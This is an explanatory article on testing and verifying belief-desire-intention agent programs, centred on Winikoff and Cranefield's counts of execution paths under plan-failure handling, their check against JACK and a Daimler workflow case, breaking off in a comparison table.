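# Testing and formal verification of belief-desire-intention agent programs

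## What is a BDI agent program, and what would count as assurance that it works?

A belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent program is software that picks its actions by matching its current goals against a library of plans written by a programmer. The name goes back to the philosopher Michael Bratman's account of practical reasoning, but in a running program the three words stand for fairly ordinary data structures. A belief is an entry in a store of facts that the program treats as true, such as "it is raining". A desire, which programmers nearly always call a goal, is something the program is to bring about. An intention is a plan already under way, together with any smaller plans it has called. An interpreter, which is the same for every program in a given language, takes in sensor readings, updates the beliefs, looks for plans that fit and carries out their steps.

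Engineers have built BDI agent systems since the 1980s for settings where circumstances change while the software runs and a fixed script would soon break. This flexibility makes it hard to be confident that the systems will work. Munroe and colleagues wrote in a 2006 report on deployed agent systems that extensive tests were mandatory but difficult, because the agents "explore realms of behaviour outside people's expectations". Winikoff and Cranefield quote that remark at the start of *On the Testability of BDI Agent Systems* (2014), which examines how hard the testing is. Their concern is assurance, which means that before a system is deployed, the people who will rely on it or answer for its failure have grounds to expect it to work.

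### Three plans for getting home

Winikoff and Cranefield's running example is an agent with one goal, to get home, and three plans for doing so.

| Plan | Context condition | Body |
|---|---|---|
| A | a train is imminent | walk to the station; check that the train is on time; catch it; walk home |
| B | it is not raining and the agent has a bicycle | cycle home |
| C | none (always true) | walk to the bus stop; check that buses are running; catch one; walk home |

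All three plans have the same trigger, the arrival of the goal "go home". A plan whose trigger matches is *relevant*. The *context condition* is a test on the agent's beliefs that determines whether the agent may use the plan now. A relevant plan whose context condition holds is *applicable*. On a dry evening with no train due, an agent that owns a bicycle has two applicable plans, B and C. The *body* is a list of steps, each of which is either an action, which can succeed or fail, or a further goal for which the interpreter must find a plan. For example, "catch the train" could be a single action or a goal with its own plans for buying a ticket.

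Bordini, Hübner and colleagues (2026), in *Encapsulating Reactive Behaviour in Goal-based Plans for Programming BDI Agents*, find this three-part plan (trigger, context, body) throughout the BDI languages, from the early dMARS system onwards. The context condition is checked against the agent's beliefs, not against the world, so an agent with an out-of-date timetable will believe that a train is due soon, choose Plan A and find out at the station that it was wrong.

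The part of the program that posts the goal does not list the ways of achieving it, and no line of code chooses between train, bicycle and bus. A programmer can therefore add a taxi plan without changing anything else. Winikoff and Cranefield regard this as a key reason for the flexibility of BDI programming. It also means that no single place in the program sets out the order in which the plans will run.

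### The execution cycle

Details vary from platform to platform, but the typical cycle runs as follows.

1. An event arrives. It may come from outside, as a sensor reading or a message, or from a plan under way that has reached a sub-goal.
2. The interpreter collects the relevant plans.
3. It evaluates their context conditions and keeps the applicable ones. If there are none, the goal fails, and so does any plan that posted it.
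4. It selects one applicable plan and runs the body step by step. Each sub-goal starts the cycle again from the top.
5. If a step fails, the rest of the body does not run and the plan fails. The interpreter then works out afresh which plans are applicable, leaves out those it has already tried, and selects another. The goal itself fails only when no untried applicable plan remains.

A plan may contain variables, so one written plan can yield several applicable instances. For example, a bus plan with a variable for the route gives one instance per route. Platforms differ in how they select among applicable plans. The BDI language Gwendolen (Dennis and Farwer, *Gwendolen*) takes the first applicable plan in its list unless the programmer overrides the rule. Winikoff and Cranefield assume nothing about selection, so their analysis holds for any policy. Real interpreters can also interleave several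 intentions, so an agent may take a step towards a different goal between checking the train and catching it.

Suppose the agent believes a train is imminent. It selects Plan A and walks to the station, but trains are delayed, so the second step fails. Rain rules out cycling (Plan B), so the agent tries Plan C, which fails because of a bus strike. If the rain has stopped by then, Plan B has become applicable and the agent may cycle home. This is possible only because the interpreter re-evaluates the context conditions after each failure. If it used only the list of applicable plans made at the start, it would never consider Plan B.

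When a BDI agent tries another plan, the effects of the failed one remain. A planning program that reaches a dead end can backtrack, since it has only been reasoning about actions, but a BDI agent has already performed them. After Plan A fails, the agent is at the station. Suppose its bicycle is still at the office and the rain has stopped. The belief "I have a bicycle" is still true, so Plan B is applicable, even though it cannot work from the station. Nothing in the three plans rules this out. Each plan is reasonable on its own, and the fault appears only when Plan A fails in this way and the agent then chooses Plan B.

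### Other ways to handle failure

The most common response to a failed plan is to try another applicable plan, but Jason, a popular platform for the agent language AgentSpeak, leaves the response to the programmer. When a plan for a goal *g* fails, the interpreter posts a failure event, written −!*g*, and the programmer may supply a plan that this event triggers. *Semantics for the Jason Variant of AgentSpeak* (Bordini and Hübner, 2010) formally defined this mechanism and explains that the failure plan can reverse the effects of earlier actions before it posts the goal again, for example by walking back to the office, where the bicycle is. Under the paper's rules, a programmer who writes no failure plan for a goal declares that the agent should not retry it, and the interpreter drops the whole intention.

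*Multiagent Systems*, a set of lecture slides by Nebel, Becker-Asano and Wölfl (2014), describes a somewhat different case, in which the goal that fails has no failure plan but a goal further down the same intention does. The interpreter finds that goal and runs its failure plan. When the failure plan finishes, the intention continues as if that goal had been achieved. This is easy to get wrong. For example, an agent at a railway station might have an outer plan with two steps, "go home" and "feed the cat", and a failure plan for "go home" that only sends an apology. After sending the apology, the agent moves on to feeding the cat, even though it is still at the station.

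2APL handles plan failure in a third way, with plan repair rules. In *2APL*, Dastani (2008) describes such a rule as having a pattern that the failed plan must match, a condition on the agent's beliefs, and a replacement plan. In his example, an agent on a grid has a plan that begins with two moves east, and the plan fails because the agent cannot make the first. The rule replaces those two moves with a detour (north, east, east, south) and then resumes the rest of the original plan, which a variable in the pattern has captured. The retry scheme would have discarded the rest of the plan. Patterns can be brittle, though. If the first move east succeeds and the second fails, the unfinished plan begins with only one move east, so this rule no longer matches unless another move east happens to follow.

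Gwendolen is closer to Jason. When an action towards a goal fails, or no plan applies to the goal, the interpreter posts a "problem goal" event, which a plan has to handle. Dennis and Farwer call dropping the goal the obvious default, but the programmer can write a plan that responds differently.

These differences limit how widely any general result about BDI programs applies. Winikoff and Cranefield analyse the retry scheme, which many platforms build in and Jason programmers can add with a short standard pattern. They exclude 2APL's repair rules because a rule can turn a failed plan into almost anything.

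### The goal-plan tree

The same program is more convenient to view as a tree. The goal "go home" is at the top, and below it are Plans A, B and C, any one of which is enough to achieve it. Below Plan A are its four steps, all of which the agent must complete in order. If a step is itself a goal, it has its own alternative plans below it, so the levels of the tree alternate between "one of these" and "all of these".

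Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, gives an example with such a second layer. His agent's goal is to get coffee from the kitchen, a colleague's office or a shop. The kitchen plan requires a staff card, and getting one is itself a goal with two alternatives, the agent's own card or a colleague's. He calls the goal-plan tree a standard abstraction of a wide range of BDI platforms, and other researchers draw it with small variations. The diagram in *Observable and Attention-Directing BDI Agents for Human-Autonomy Teaming* (2021) puts the context conditions on the lines that join a goal to its plans. This makes it easy to see that the agent recovers from failure by going back up to the goal and down another line.

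A run of the program starts at the top goal. The program picks a plan at each goal, and each action either succeeds or fails. After a failure, the program returns to the goal above and picks from the remaining plans. On the evening when the train is delayed but the buses are running, the run is: walk to the station, check the train (fails), walk to the bus stop, check the buses, catch one, walk home. One complete sequence, with its successes and failures, is a *path*. Winikoff and Cranefield define BDI execution this way in a Prolog program of about fifteen lines, which lets them count the paths and show that there are very many.

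### Success and correctness

The interpreter counts a run as successful if some plan for the top goal reaches the end of its body, and as failed otherwise. This verdict doesn't establish whether the agent behaved correctly, as two examples from Winikoff and Cranefield show. A traffic-controller agent might achieve its goal by turning every light at an intersection green. Each action works, so the run succeeds, but the behaviour is incorrect. If the same agent has the goal of routing cars from one point to another, and an accident has blocked a key bridge between them, the correct behaviour is to fail.

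A plan succeeds if its steps execute, but it is correct only if it conforms to a specification, which is not part of the program. Some languages narrow this gap slightly. Gwendolen has "achievement goals", which stay in force until the agent holds the corresponding belief, and "perform goals", which lapse once the steps are done. An achievement goal guards against a plan that finishes without having the desired effect. It does not help in the traffic lights example, where the problem is how the agent reaches its goal.

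Sometimes the program does not record what a plan is for. BDI languages let a change in beliefs trigger a plan directly, as when a robot drives to its charging station on a low-battery reading. Bordini and colleagues object that the plan's purpose, keeping the charge above some threshold, then exists only in the designer's mind and not in the source code or the running intention. A tester who wants to know whether the robot behaved correctly has to ask the designer what the plan was meant to achieve.

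### Testing

SWEBOK's *Software Testing*, a chapter in a reference guide to software engineering, defines testing as checking that a program behaves as expected on a finite set of cases, suitably chosen from the usually infinite set of possible executions. It adds that an input alone is not always enough to specify a test. It is not enough for the go-home agent, because a tester who wants to repeat the evening of the bus strike must fix the initial beliefs, the outcome of each action and the moment when the rain stops.

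A *test adequacy criterion* is a rule for deciding when a finite set of tests is enough. Pezzè and Young (2007) describe it as a set of obligations, which a collection of tests satisfies if all the tests pass and each obligation is met by at least one of them. *Software Unit Test Coverage and Adequacy* (Zhu, Hall and May, 1997) surveys many such criteria, two of which matter for BDI programs. The *all-edges* criterion, also known as branch coverage, requires the tests to take every branch of the program between them, and the *all-paths* criterion requires them to follow every complete path.

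All-paths can require far more tests than all-edges. For a conventional program with ten independent if-then-else choices in a row, two tests can satisfy all-edges, one taking every "then" branch and the other every "else" branch. All-paths requires 2¹⁰, or 1,024. Even all-paths doesn't require testing a path with more than one set of input values. Winikoff and Cranefield point out that a program consisting of the single statement *x* := *x* × *x* has one path, so one test with one value of *x* covers it.

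Every test also needs a *test oracle*, which decides whether the observed run was correct. In *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, Barr, Harman and colleagues define the oracle problem as the difficulty of telling correct behaviour from incorrect for a given input. They observe that without an automated oracle, a human has to judge. A BDI interpreter's own report of success cannot serve as the oracle, as the green lights show.

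### Model checking, "always" and "eventually"

The other main source of assurance is proof. *Model checking* automatically explores every state a system can reach to decide whether a stated property holds. If the property fails, the tool can usually produce a run that violates it, which a programmer can then study. Traditionally, an engineer first writes a simplified model of the system for the tool to explore. *Program model checking* explores the program's own code instead, and Agent Java PathFinder is a framework that does this for BDI programs. Either way, the result covers every run of the model or program with the stand-in used for the outside world, and it applies only to the stated property.

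Properties of this sort describe whole runs, so engineers write them in a logic with operators for time. *Always p* is true of a run if *p* holds in every state from now on. Checking "Always, the two crossing roads do not both have a green light" would have revealed the traffic controller's fault. *Eventually p* is true if *p* holds in at least one state, now or later. "Eventually, the agent is at home" is false of the go-home agent, because all three of its plans fail on a night of delays, strikes and steady rain. To have a chance of being true, a property must include its conditions, as in "Always, if the agent has the goal of going home and the buses keep running, then eventually it is home."

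The two operators also differ in what it takes to refute them. One bad state in one test refutes an "always" property. An "eventually" property is harder to refute by testing, because an agent that has not reached home after an hour might still do so in the next minute, so in practice the tester has to set a time limit. A model checker can refute the property by finding a run that ends, or loops forever, without the agent reaching home.

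## How many ways can a BDI program run, and why does failure handling multiply them?

The all-paths criterion requires a separate test for each path through a program. Winikoff and Cranefield derive the number of paths for BDI programs that respond to a failed plan by trying another. The derivation uses only multiplication, addition and counting orderings, and readers can check the smallest cases by listing the paths.

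Take a program with one goal and two plans, each of which consists of a single action, *a* in one plan and *b* in the other. If a failed plan ended the run, there would be four paths, because the program can choose either action and that action can succeed or fail. With failure handling there are six:

- *a* succeeds
- *b* succeeds
- *a* fails, then *b* succeeds
- *b* fails, then *a* succeeds
- *a* fails, then *b* fails
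- *b* fails, then *a* fails

Four of these six paths achieve the goal. Failure handling replaces each path that would have ended at a failed action with two longer ones.

Even the go-home agent has too many paths to list comfortably. If all three of its plans stay applicable throughout and every step is a single action, Plans A and C can each fail in four ways, one for each step, and Plan B can fail in one. Without failure handling, there are 12 paths, 3 successful and 9 failed. With failure handling, 3 paths succeed on the first plan, 18 on the second and 48 on the third. Another 96 fail, since the three plans can fail in 4 × 1 × 4 = 16 combinations and the agent can try them in six orders. The total is 165 paths for a program with nine actions. Adding a taxi plan with only one action raises it to 790.

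### The assumptions behind the general formulas

To get formulas for programs of any size, Winikoff and Cranefield assume a regular goal-plan tree, described by four numbers:

- Every goal has *j* applicable plans.
- Every plan has *k* sub-goals, except the plans at the bottom of the tree, which have none.
- All branches are equally long, and the depth *d* is the number of layers of goals.
- Every plan has ℓ actions before its first sub-goal, ℓ between each sub-goal and the next, and ℓ after the last. A plan at the bottom consists of ℓ actions and nothing else.

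They also assume that each action has one way to succeed and one way to fail, and that any action can fail at any time, with no model of the outside world to rule out combinations of failures. Sub-goals run one after another. Running them in parallel would raise the totals, since two sequences of 13 steps can interleave in 10,400,600 ways.

The tree contains only applicable plans, and the program may include many more. If a goal has ten plans whose context conditions exclude one another, and those conditions do not change during the run, then *j* is 1 for that goal and the agent has nothing to fall back on. A large plan library therefore does not guarantee many paths, because the number of paths depends on how many other plans the agent can try when one fails.

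The formulas treat every untried plan as usable, but in a real run the context conditions of the remaining plans may all be false, and the goal then fails. Winikoff and Cranefield regard leaving out these failures as conservative, because including them would add paths. They accept that regular trees are unrealistic and compare their results with a program from industry.

### Deriving the formulas

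The calculation works upwards from the bottom of the tree. At each level, let *s* and *f* be the numbers of successful and failed paths through one plan, and let *S* and *F* be the corresponding numbers for the goal above it.

Without failure handling, the program picks one of the *j* plans and the goal succeeds or fails with it:

*S* = *j* × *s*

*F* = *j* × *f*

A plan succeeds only if all *k* of its sub-goals do. Any successful path through one sub-goal can go with any successful path through the next, so the numbers multiply:

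*s* = *S*ᵏ

Here *S* refers to the sub-goals below the plan. The plan's own actions don't affect this count, because each can succeed in only one way. A plan at the bottom has *s* = 1. Applying the two rules for success in turn from bottom to top gives *j* raised to the power 1 + *k* + *k*² + … + *k*ᵈ⁻¹. With two plans per goal, two sub-goals per plan and three layers of goals, there are 2⁷, or 128, successful paths.

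Failed paths take more work, since a plan can fail at several points. Consider a plan with two sub-goals and one action in each gap, so that its body is action, sub-goal, action, sub-goal, action. It can fail in five places:

| Where the plan fails | Number of paths |
|---|---|
| first action | 1 |
| first sub-goal | *F* |
| second action, after the first sub-goal succeeds | *S* |
| second sub-goal, after the first succeeds | *S* × *F* |
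| last action, after both sub-goals succeed | *S* × *S* |

A failure late in the plan contributes far more paths than one at the start, because every way of getting that far counts separately. The sum for any *k* and ℓ is

*f* = ℓ + (*F* + ℓ*S*) × (1 + *S* + *S*² + … + *S*ᵏ⁻¹)

and a plan at the bottom has *f* = ℓ.

Failure handling happens at goals, so the two rules for plans stay as they are and only the rules for goals change. A goal now fails only when all *j* plans have failed. Each plan can fail in *f* ways, and the agent can try the plans in *j*! orders (*j* factorial, or *j* × (*j* − 1) × … × 1):

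*F* = *j*! × *f*ʲ

A goal succeeds if some number of plans fail, possibly none, and the next one succeeds. There are *j* choices for a plan that succeeds straight away. If one plan fails first, there are *j* choices for the failed plan, *f* ways for it to fail, and *j* − 1 choices for the plan that then succeeds. Continuing until only one plan is left gives

*S* = *s* × [*j* + *j*(*j* − 1)*f* + *j*(*j* − 1)(*j* − 2)*f*² + … + *j*! × *f*ʲ⁻¹]

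With two plans per goal, this simplifies to *S* = 2*s*(1 + *f*) and *F* = 2*f*². Setting *s* = *f* = 1 gives the 4 successful and 2 failed paths listed earlier.

These formulas depend on the interpreter keeping track of the plans it has tried. Winikoff and Cranefield point out that if the interpreter posted the goal again with every plan still available, there would be infinitely many paths, since the same plan could fail over and over.

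### Working up a small tree

The following table applies the formulas to a tree with two plans per goal, two sub-goals per plan and one action in each gap (*j* = *k* = 2, ℓ = 1).

| Level | Successful, no failure handling | Failed, no failure handling | Successful, with failure handling | Failed, with failure handling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom plan | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Goal at depth 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
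| Plan above it | 4 | 13 | 16 | 31 |
| Goal at depth 2 | 8 | 26 | 1,024 | 1,922 |
| Plan above it | 64 | 307 | 1,048,576 | 3,019,651 |
| Goal at depth 3 | 128 | 614 | 6,332,669,231,104 | 18,236,584,323,602 |

In the columns with failure handling, the goal at depth 1 has 4 successful and 2 failed paths. A plan with two such sub-goals succeeds in 4² = 16 ways and fails in 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 31 ways. The goal one level up has two of these plans, with only 14 actions in total, yet it succeeds in 2 × 16 × (1 + 31) = 1,024 ways and fails in 2 × 31² = 1,922 ways.

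The same calculation applies at the next layer. A plan can succeed in 1,024² = 1,048,576 ways and fail in 1 + 1,922 + 1,024 + (1,024 × 1,922) + 1,024² = 3,019,651 ways. The top-level goal can therefore succeed in 2 × 1,048,576 × 3,019,652 ways, or just over 6.3 trillion.

The full tree has 21 goals, 42 plans and 62 actions, and a run without failures performs 13 actions. It would be a small program by most standards. Winikoff and Cranefield had expected depth and branching to raise the number of paths, but were surprised by how much failure handling raised it.

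### Larger trees

Their other examples are still small, with two or three plans per goal, three or four sub-goals per plan, and one action in each gap.

| *j*, *k*, *d* | Goals | Actions | Successful, no failure handling | Failed, no failure handling | Successful, with failure handling | Failed, with failure handling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 3 | 21 | 62 | 128 | 614 | 6.33 × 10¹² | 1.82 × 10¹³ |
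| 3, 3, 3 | 91 | 363 | 1,594,323 | 6,337,425 | 1.02 × 10¹⁰⁷ | 2.56 × 10¹⁰⁷ |
| 2, 3, 4 | 259 | 776 | 1,099,511,627,776 | 6,523,509,472,174 | 1.82 × 10¹⁵⁷ | 7.23 × 10¹⁵⁷ |
| 3, 4, 3 | 157 | 627 | 10,460,353,203 | 41,754,963,603 | 3.13 × 10¹⁸⁴ | 7.82 × 10¹⁸⁴ |

Satisfying the all-paths criterion for the tree with 91 goals would take more than 10¹⁰⁷ tests. *BDI Agent Testability Revisited* (Winikoff, 2017) showed that the weaker all-edges criterion needs far fewer on the same trees.

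In the last two rows, failure handling reverses which tree has more successful paths. If a failed plan ends the run, the tree with 259 goals has about a hundred times as many as the tree with 157 goals. With failure handling, the smaller tree has about 10²⁷ times as many as the larger one. The smaller tree has three plans per goal and the larger one has two, and with failure handling an extra plan per goal adds many more paths than an extra layer does.

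### Where the paths come from

Failed attempts make a run longer, which adds points at which something different could have happened. In the tree with 62 actions, a run without failures performs 13, but the longest run performs all 62, because it tries every plan and each plan that fails does so at its last action. With two plans per goal, failure handling multiplies the number of successful paths through a goal by 1 + *f*. This factor is 2 for a goal at the bottom of the tree, 32 for a goal in the middle layer and 3,019,652 for the goal at the top.

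The factors multiply because sub-goals run in sequence. A run without failures passes through one goal at the top, two in the middle layer and four at the bottom, so the combined factor is 3,019,652 × 32² × 2⁴, or about 49 billion. Multiplying this by 128 gives the 6.3 trillion successful paths in the table.

Part of that increase comes from the order in which the agent tries its plans. If the order were fixed at every goal and all the plans stayed applicable, the factorials would drop out of the formulas and the same tree would have 12,549,152 successful paths, about 500,000 times fewer than 6.3 trillion. A fixed order without failure handling would leave exactly one. Even in an interpreter such as Gwendolen's, which by default takes the first applicable plan in its list, the order in which plans run can change when the list does not, as when the rain stops only after the go-home agent has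 tried the train and the bus. Winikoff and Cranefield allow every order for this reason, so their totals are an upper estimate for a program whose context conditions rarely change during a run.

### Adding one plan

Programmers extend BDI programs by adding plans, so it helps to know what one more plan costs. Winikoff and Cranefield let the number of plans differ from layer to layer and derive a rule for the goal that receives the new plan. Write *S*(*j*) for the number of successful paths through a goal with *j* plans. Then

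*S*(*j* + 1) = (*j* + 1) × [*s* + *f* × *S*(*j*)]

The proof uses generating functions, which represent a whole sequence of numbers as a single algebraic expression, but the result can be understood without them. The agent has *j* + 1 choices for the plan it tries first. That plan can succeed in *s* ways, which ends the run, or fail in *f* ways, after which the goal has to succeed with the remaining *j* plans.

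If each plan has a single action, *s* and *f* are both 1, and goals with one to five plans have 1, 4, 15, 64 and 325 successful paths respectively. The number grows much faster higher in a tree, where *f* is large. The number of failed paths follows a simpler rule, *F*(*j* + 1) = (*j* + 1) × *f* × *F*(*j*). In the tree with 62 actions, each plan for the top goal can fail in 3,019,651 ways, so adding a third plan of the same shape would multiply the number of failed paths by 3 × 3,019,651, or about nine million. The number of successful paths would grow by almost the same factor.

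A tester who measures progress by all-paths coverage would therefore lose nearly all of it with one such addition, because the paths already covered would be about one nine-millionth of the new total.

### How often a run fails

In every row of the table of larger trees, failed paths outnumber successful ones, and failure handling increases the number of both. Failure handling can still make failure less likely, because the paths are not equally likely. In the program with two one-action plans, two of the six paths end in failure, but a run takes one of them only if both actions fail. If each action fails 5% of the time, independently of the other, only 0.25% of runs end in failure.

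Winikoff and Cranefield extend this calculation to whole trees. Without failure handling, a run succeeds only if all its actions succeed. In a tree of depth 4 with three plans per goal, three sub-goals per plan, and one action before each sub-goal and after the last, a run without failures performs 79 actions. If each action fails 5% of the time, the chance that all 79 succeed is 0.95⁷⁹, or under 2%.

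With failure handling, a goal fails only if all three of its plans fail, so its failure probability is the cube of the probability for one plan. A bottom plan fails 5% of the time, so the goal above it fails 0.0125% of the time. A plan one level up has four actions and three such sub-goals, and it fails about 18.6% of the time, almost entirely because of its own actions. Cubing this gives 0.64% for the goal at depth 2. Repeating the calculation gives the figures for the deeper trees.

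| Chance that an action fails | Depth | Goal fails, no failure handling | Goal fails, with failure handling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2 | 30% | 0.64% |
| 5% | 3 | 72% | 0.81% |
| 5% | 4 | 98% | 0.86% |
| 1% | 2 | 7% | 0.006% |
| 1% | 3 | 22% | 0.006% |
| 1% | 4 | 55% | 0.006% |

Once it can retry, the depth of the tree has little effect on how often the agent fails. Each goal recovers from most of the failures below it, so few reach the plan above. If 5% of actions fail, the failure rate levels off just under 0.9% as the tree gets deeper. This is good evidence that BDI programs are robust, at least where the alternatives are independent.

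This makes the program hard to test, because running it for longer under normal conditions mostly repeats the behaviour where nothing goes wrong. If each action has a 1% chance of failing, a tester would see the top goal fail about once in 16,000 runs, and most of the successful paths would be just as hard to reach. At depth 3, 78% of runs contain no failed action, and each of these runs follows one of the 1,594,323 successful paths that exist without failure handling. The remaining 22% of runs are spread across the other 10¹⁰⁷ or so paths.

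A tester can reach a particular failed path by forcing actions to fail instead of waiting for them to fail, but must still choose which of the 10¹⁰⁷ paths to test.

### When failures are not independent

The low failure rates depend on Winikoff and Cranefield's simplifying assumption that actions fail independently, which can be wrong. Heavy snow, for example, can stop the trains and buses and make cycling impossible, so plans to travel by each would tend to fail together. Cubing the failure probability of one plan would then give far too low a probability that all three fail. A programmer who writes alternative plans for the same goal may also build the same mistaken belief into all of them.

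They also examine the possibility that none of the alternative plans is applicable. Suppose there is a fixed chance of this each time a goal needs a plan, both at the start and after each failure. With 5% action failure and a 5% chance that no plan applies, the top goal fails 9.4% of the time at depth 2, 12.8% at depth 3 and 16.5% at depth 4. Depth matters again because a goal with no applicable plan cannot recover from failures below it.

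When actions are reliable, even a small chance that no plan applies has a visible effect. With 1% action failure, adding a 0.5% chance that no plan applies raises the top goal's failure rate from 0.006% to between 0.5% and 0.6%, depending on depth. Winikoff and Cranefield conclude that a chance that is low relative to action failure does not significantly affect the probabilities. That seems to understate the effect in this case, where the failure rate rises by a factor of 80 or more. Once actions are fairly reliable, gaps in the context conditions would account for nearly all of the failures, so a programmer would do better to look for those gaps than to add retries.

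### Limiting the number of failures

Many of the 10¹⁰⁷ paths are unrealistic because they require action after action to fail, and an engineer might reasonably choose not to test them. Excluding them greatly reduces the total, but not always enough to make testing every remaining path practical.

The tree with two plans per goal, two sub-goals per plan and a depth of 2 has 2,946 paths, few enough to examine them all. Of these, 8 contain no failed action, 80 contain at most one, 426 at most two and 1,250 at most three. No path contains more than six. Adding one more layer of goals raises the number of paths without failures from 8 to 128, and the number with at most one failure from 80 to 11,776, which an automated test system could plausibly run. In a 2008 version of their analysis, Winikoff and Cranefield found that this deeper tree has 1,186,693,266 paths with at most five failures. For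 the tree with three plans per goal, three sub-goals per plan and a depth of 3, they found about 4.4 × 10³⁶ paths with at most ten failures.

Nobody could obtain such figures by listing paths. Generating functions make them possible by keeping a record of length and failures during the count. Each path becomes a product in which every action contributes an *x* and every failed action also contributes a *y*. A successful action is then *x* and a failed one is *xy*. The earlier formulas still apply, with these expressions in place of plain numbers. For the goal with two one-action plans, the successful paths come to

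2*x*(1 + *xy*) = 2*x* + 2*x*²*y*

The first term stands for two paths with one action each and no failures, and the second stands for two paths with two actions each, one of which failed. The failed paths are represented by 2*x*²*y*², which stands for two paths with two actions each, both of which failed. For a larger tree, a computer multiplies out the expressions and adds up the terms that satisfy the limit.

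In the 2014 paper, Winikoff and Cranefield limit the failure rate, which is the share of a path's actions that fail. These are the results for the tree with three plans per goal, three sub-goals per plan and a depth of 3.

| Highest failure rate allowed | Successful paths | Failed paths |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8.7 × 10⁴⁷ | 4.8 × 10⁴⁴ |
| 20% | 6.7 × 10⁷⁷ | 1.0 × 10⁷⁷ |
| 30% | 2.7 × 10⁹⁶ | 1.2 × 10⁹⁶ |
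| no limit | 1.02 × 10¹⁰⁷ | 2.56 × 10¹⁰⁷ |

Limiting the failure rate to 10% removes all but a tiny fraction of the paths but still leaves far too many to test. Most paths have a failure rate above 40%, for the same reason that failure handling multiplies paths. Failures lead to further attempts, which make paths longer, and there are many more long paths than short ones.

A 10% limit on the failure rate still allows up to 36 failures in this program's longest runs, which contain 363 actions. The limit of ten failures is stricter for those runs, so it leaves 10³⁶ paths rather than 10⁴⁷. Choosing a limit means making an assumption about the environment. A tester who allows only one failure per run assumes that two never occur in the same run, which excludes evenings when the go-home agent faces both delayed trains and a bus strike.

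### Programs that repeat a goal

So far the trees have been finite, but a BDI plan can also post the goal that triggered it. For the goal "go home", a walking agent might have one plan that walks one block and then posts "go home" again, and another that opens the front door. The goal's tree then contains a copy of itself, so it is infinitely deep and has infinitely many paths. Testers usually handle this by counting only paths up to a certain length.

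Winikoff and Cranefield count the paths through a program with two plans, one action in each, and one reference back to the goal. They limit each path to 62 actions, the length of the longest path in the tree with 21 goals. Within that limit, the program has about 3.8 × 10¹³ successful paths, six times as many as the tree, even though it contains only two actions. It has far fewer failed paths, about 4.3 × 10⁹ compared with 1.82 × 10¹³ in the tree.

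With a limit of 363 actions, the program has about 1.9 × 10⁷⁶ successful paths and 6.1 × 10⁵⁴ failed ones. Both figures are well below those for the finite tree with the same longest path, because each goal has only two plans. The short text of a recursive program is therefore a poor guide to how many tests all-paths testing would require, even when the length of a run is limited.

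## Do these counts show that testing cannot give assurance?

Winikoff and Cranefield conclude from their counts that testing a whole BDI system is not feasible. They call a program easy to test to the extent that an adequate set of tests is small enough to be feasible. An adequate set must satisfy the all-paths criterion, which requires a test for every path through the program. By that standard, tens of thousands of tests are far too few for a program with 10¹³ paths, because they cover only a tiny fraction of a percent of the paths. The conclusion holds only if real BDI programs resemble the model, if ordinary software does not face the same problem, and if assurance requires a test for every path.

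### Checking the model against JACK

To check that their model runs plans as a real interpreter does, Winikoff and Cranefield wrote two small trees in the language of JACK, an industrial BDI platform. One was the goal with two one-action plans. In the other, the top goal had two plans, each consisting of an action, a sub-goal and another action, and each sub-goal had two one-action plans. Every action printed its name and then either carried on or failed. Each program received a number as input, which determined which actions failed and which plan JACK tried first. A test harness ran the programs with every possible input.

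JACK produced 6 different traces for the small tree and 162 for the larger one (64 successful and 98 failed), exactly the traces that the model predicts. JACK descends from PRS, one of the earliest BDI systems, so Winikoff and Cranefield argue that the match extends to related platforms, including dMARS and JAM. The check is narrow because both plans for each goal were always applicable and the harness decided which actions failed. It confirms that JACK retries plans as the formulas assume, but it does not show whether industrial programs have trees that produce such large numbers.

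### A workflow program at Daimler

Few published accounts of industrial BDI systems include a goal-plan tree. Winikoff and Cranefield found one in a 2008 paper by Burmeister and colleagues about a prototype at Daimler that used BDI agents to run business processes. The paper reports 60 achievement goals on up to seven levels, 85 plans and about 100 context variables, which are the facts that context conditions test. The count uses the 57 goals shown in the published diagram.

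The diagram doesn't show how many actions each plan contains, so Winikoff and Cranefield tried three values.

| Actions per plan | Successful, no failure handling | Failed, no failure handling | Successful, with failure handling | Failed, with failure handling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 294,912 | 812,651 | 9.66 × 10¹¹ | 6.27 × 10¹¹ |
| 2 | 294,912 | 1,625,302 | 6.28 × 10¹⁵ | 8.96 × 10¹⁵ |
| 4 | 294,912 | 3,250,604 | 2.98 × 10²⁰ | 9.69 × 10²⁰ |

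Testing even the smallest total, about 1.6 trillion paths, would take 50 years at a thousand tests per second. But that total is smaller than the one for the regular tree with 21 goals, and far smaller than the 10¹⁰⁷ paths of the regular tree with 91. In the Daimler tree, only the goals at the bottom have alternative plans. Every higher goal breaks down into a fixed set of further goals, so retrying never happens near the top, where it would add the most paths. The regular trees are therefore a poor guide to a program with this structure.

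Winikoff and Cranefield regard their figures as lower bounds, because the real plans contain decisions of their own and are not plain lists of actions. But their model leaves out the context conditions, which could make the true number lower. If the 100 context variables usually leave only one usable plan for a goal, the program has far fewer paths than the table shows. Burmeister and colleagues had also added conditions under which the program skips a goal. Winikoff and Cranefield could not run the system to measure how much these conditions matter, because they did not have access to it. They analysed the shape of a single application, and they say that a range of applications would be better evidence.

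The Daimler developers did find testing difficult. They specified ten test scenarios that one process model had to cover, and reported that it was a big challenge to find context conditions that gave the correct execution in all ten. Winikoff and Cranefield quote this as a sign that the number of behaviours caused problems, but Burmeister and colleagues attribute most of the complexity to dependencies between plans that share context variables. Setting one variable to "true" could activate many goals, start some plans and skip other goals, so a change made for one scenario could break another. A path count does not measure this difficulty, which would remain even if the program never retried a plan.

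### Comparison with ordinary programs

If all-paths testing is infeasible for every program of a reasonable size, the large path counts don't show that agent programs are especially hard to test. Winikoff and Cranefield therefore counted the paths through ordinary procedural programs, built from single statements combined in sequence or as the alternatives of an if-then-else. They left out loops, as in most of their BDI analysis. The path counts of two pieces of program are multiplied when the pieces run in sequence and added when they are alternatives.

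For a given number of statements, the program with the most paths is a series of three-way choices. For example, six statements give 3 × 3 = 9 paths as two groups of three, but only 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 as three groups of two. A program with *m* statements can have up to 3 to the power *m*/3 paths if *m* is a multiple of three, and the formulas for other values are slightly different. With 363 statements, the maximum is 3¹²¹, or 5.39 × 10⁵⁷.

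| Statements or actions | Most paths in a procedural program | Paths in the BDI program |
|---|---|---|
| 62 | 6,973,568,802 | 2.5 × 10¹³ |
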